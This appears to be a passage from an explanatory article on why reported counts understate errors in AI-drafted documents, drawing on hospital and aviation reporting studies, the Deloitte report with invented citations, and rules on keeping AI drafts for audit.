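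A single refusal letter could still qualify because of its consequences. Suppose an AI system wrongly finds a patient ineligible for a public health service, an official signs the refusal, and the patient is hospitalised for lack of treatment. Under the draft guidance, the AI would count as an indirect cause even though a person made the decision. But someone would have to trace the hospital stay back through the letter to the AI.

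The same fault in thousands of letters might also qualify, if it breached rights under EU law. But if 200 local offices each notice two or three wrong letters, each office may consider its few mistakes too minor to meet the reporting threshold, and nobody will learn that there were 500 of them.

### What hospitals and aviation learned

Hospitals have measured how much voluntary reporting misses by comparing reports with the medical records of the same patients. David Classen and colleagues did this in a 2011 *Health Affairs* paper, using 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the records for clues, such as a dose of an antidote, and read further to see whether treatment had harmed the patient. They found 354 harmful events. A method based on the hospitals' administrative data found 35, and voluntary reports contained 4.

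Staff had reported only four of the 393 events the study counted, or about 1% (95% interval 0.4% to 2.6%). Reviewers could have missed harm that nobody wrote down, which would make the true share lower.

The US health department's inspector general obtained a higher figure, about 14%, in 2012. Doctors had reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients, and investigators then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events their reporting systems contained. The main reason events were missing was that staff had not thought them reportable, which was true of roughly three fifths of all the events. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

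The hospital studies are a good reason to expect that most errors go unreported, but an agency can't reliably use their percentages to correct its own count, because the rates may not hold for AI-drafted letters. A nurse often sees the patient who has had a bad reaction, whereas the official who approved a wrong letter may never hear from the recipient. The two rates also give very different estimates. If an agency has 10 reports, a reporting rate of 1% implies 1,000 errors and a rate of 14% implies about 70.

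Aviation has one of the oldest voluntary reporting systems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. Even with that incentive, NASA warns that its data cannot show how common a problem is. One area may appear to have more near-collisions than another only because pilots there know the system better and are more willing to use it. The reports do give a minimum, so if pilots report 800 separate deviations from course in a year, at least 800 happened.

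### More reports, fewer errors

As with the tally of court cases, a rise in reports does not prove that errors have become more common. Reports can rise while errors fall if the organisation has just made reporting easier.

The next year, the agency with 1,000 wrong letters and 25 reports sends another 10,000 letters, but better software has cut the number of wrong ones to 500. The agency has also added a "report an error" button to the letter program and promised not to discipline anyone who uses it. As before, people notice 30% of the errors (150) and consider half of those worth reporting (75). Everyone now knows where to report, and they report 60 of the 75. Reports have risen from 25 to 60 even though the number of wrong letters has halved.

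A manager who saw only the reports might withdraw the better software. The agency could estimate the actual error rate by auditing a random sample of letters from each year. About 430 letters a year would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%.

In a 1996 hospital study, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, reported that nursing teams with better leadership and working relationships had *higher* recorded rates of medication error. She concluded that these teams were probably more willing to talk about their mistakes. She studied only a small number of teams, but her explanation fits what NASA says about pilots.

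Counts can also rise because editors change their rules. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules. The October 2026 version of its guide makes explicit that a long-running campaign and a single event within it can each have a separate record. If editors create separate records more often than before, the number of incidents will grow without any new harm.

Comparing AI tools by their number of reports is unreliable, as is comparing small and large law firms by their recorded court cases. One tool may have more reports because people use it for more documents, or because its users are more willing to report errors. The AI Incident Database shows how many incidents mention each company or system, but Atherton and McGregor caution that these counts reflect how editors currently label records and may change after a clean-up.

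### What one report can do

A single report can show that a specific failure is possible, which an average error rate can't. Suppose an accountant finds that a bookkeeping AI has started to read 3/4/2026 on British invoices as 4 March instead of 3 April. Other firms could then search their own ledgers for the same error, checking only invoices dated from the 1st to the 12th of a month, since higher numbers can't be read as months. A random audit of 300 entries in one firm might not include such an invoice, or the auditor might take the error for an isolated slip.

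The report is useful because it explains how the error happened. A report saying only "Our AI got some dates wrong" would not tell anyone where to look. Reports of real incidents often lack this detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by practitioners of AI incident reporting, finds that uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm, its severity and the technical details is unavoidable. A reporter outside the organisation usually sees only the finished document.

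### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the Australian employment department published a 237-page report it had commissioned from Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting and accounting firms, for about A$440,000. The report assessed the system the government uses to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, its title was outside her field, and it did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the media, as the Associated Press reported in October 2025.

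Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected report disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not publicly say AI had produced the errors, though invented books and quotations are typical of language models.

Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's caught the false references. Someone with no knowledge of welfare law could have discovered that one of the cited books didn't exist by searching for each in a library catalogue. Rudge recognised the book as fake because he knew the supposed author's work. He could read the report only because the department had published it, and the errors became news because he was willing to contact journalists.

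Most documents do not have a reader like Rudge. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a false reference and reporting it. If 300 people read a public report, the chance that at least one of them reports the error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If five people read an internal report, the chance is about 5%. Out of 100 public and 100 internal reports, each containing one false reference, about 95 public and 5 internal errors would be reported. Someone counting only reported errors would think public reports were about 19 times as likely to contain a false reference, even though every report in both groups contained one.

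A benefits letter may have only one reader, who probably does not know the rules. A lack of incident reports about such letters is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

### The records that counting needs

An office can count the errors the AI made and the errors reviewers caught only if it keeps some record of how it produced each document. Even a perfect audit of the finished documents can't show either number.

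| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Whether staff used AI | The denominator for AI-assisted work |
| Which model and version | Whether the error rate changed after an update |
| The AI's first draft | The drafting error rate |
| The edits | Which errors people corrected and which they added |
| Who reviewed it | Whether some reviewers catch more than others |

Suppose an auditor compares 300 first drafts with the final versions and finds that 30 drafts contained an error and reviewers corrected 24 of them. The drafting error rate was 10%, the catch rate 80% and the escape rate 2%. With only the final versions, the auditor would still find 6 wrong documents and calculate the 2% escape rate. But a drafting error rate of 2.5% and a catch rate of 20% would also produce that result. The office needs to know which is true, because in the first case it should look for a better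 AI tool and in the second for a better way of reviewing.

The first draft also shows who made an error. If the draft gave the right date and the final letter gives a wrong one, the reviewer made the error.

Some software is designed to discard this evidence. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body camera audio. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the program did not keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If one of its reports wrongly stated that a suspect had threatened someone, a defence lawyer could compare it with the recording but could not tell whether the AI or the officer had written the false sentence.

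Since January 2026, California has required police agencies to keep the first draft of any official report written with AI for as long as they keep the report itself. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm having reviewed it. The agency must also record who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from. These records would let an auditor measure how often the drafts contain errors and what share of those errors officers catch. But the program's name may not identify the version of the model behind it, so the auditor might be unable to tell whether an update had changed the results.

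The EU's rules are less demanding. Once they apply, they will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If someone discovers a year later that a refusal was wrong, the log may be gone. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Freshfields notes that the draft guidance gives changes to log files as an example of such an alteration.

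Audit firms have kept few records of this kind about their own AI. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality, so they could not have shown whether the tools made audits better or worse. Where they tracked use, they did so largely to manage software licences. A count of licences cannot serve as the denominator for an error rate, because one person with a licence may use the tool on one audit or on fifty.

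### Reasons for not keeping drafts

Organisations have good reasons to delete drafts. A benefits draft may contain a claimant's medical history and bank details, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. EU data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. An early draft may also contain a false statement about someone, such as a mistaken warning of suicidal thoughts, which could do harm if a later reader took it for a finding.

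Legal privilege protects lawyers' confidential communications with clients and, in the United States, much of the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A log of a lawyer's AI prompts could reveal the weaknesses the lawyer saw in the client's case. If the law firm shows the log to an outside researcher, an opponent may argue that the firm has given up the protection.

Liability gives firms another reason to keep as few records as possible. If a client sues over an error, a year of saved drafts may show that the firm knew how often its AI was wrong. The same drafts could help a careful firm prove that it caught nearly every error, but a firm that has never measured what share of errors it catches can't know in advance whether the drafts would help or hurt its case. Aviation reduced a similar fear by limiting penalties and removing names from reports, and legislators could give comparable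 protection to error records that offices collect for audits.

An office that only wants to estimate its error rates doesn't need to keep every draft. It could record the tool, the version and the reviewer for every document, and save the full draft and edits for a random 5%. For 10,000 documents a year, that gives 500 complete records, which the office could delete after the audit unless it expects a lawsuit. A computer would have to decide whether to include each document in the sample when the AI writes the draft, before anyone knows whether the draft is good.

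This compromise would rarely help someone challenge a particular decision, because there is a 95% chance that the office no longer has the draft. Where a document can send someone to prison or stop their income, there is a strong case for keeping every draft for as long as the decision is kept, as California requires for police reports.
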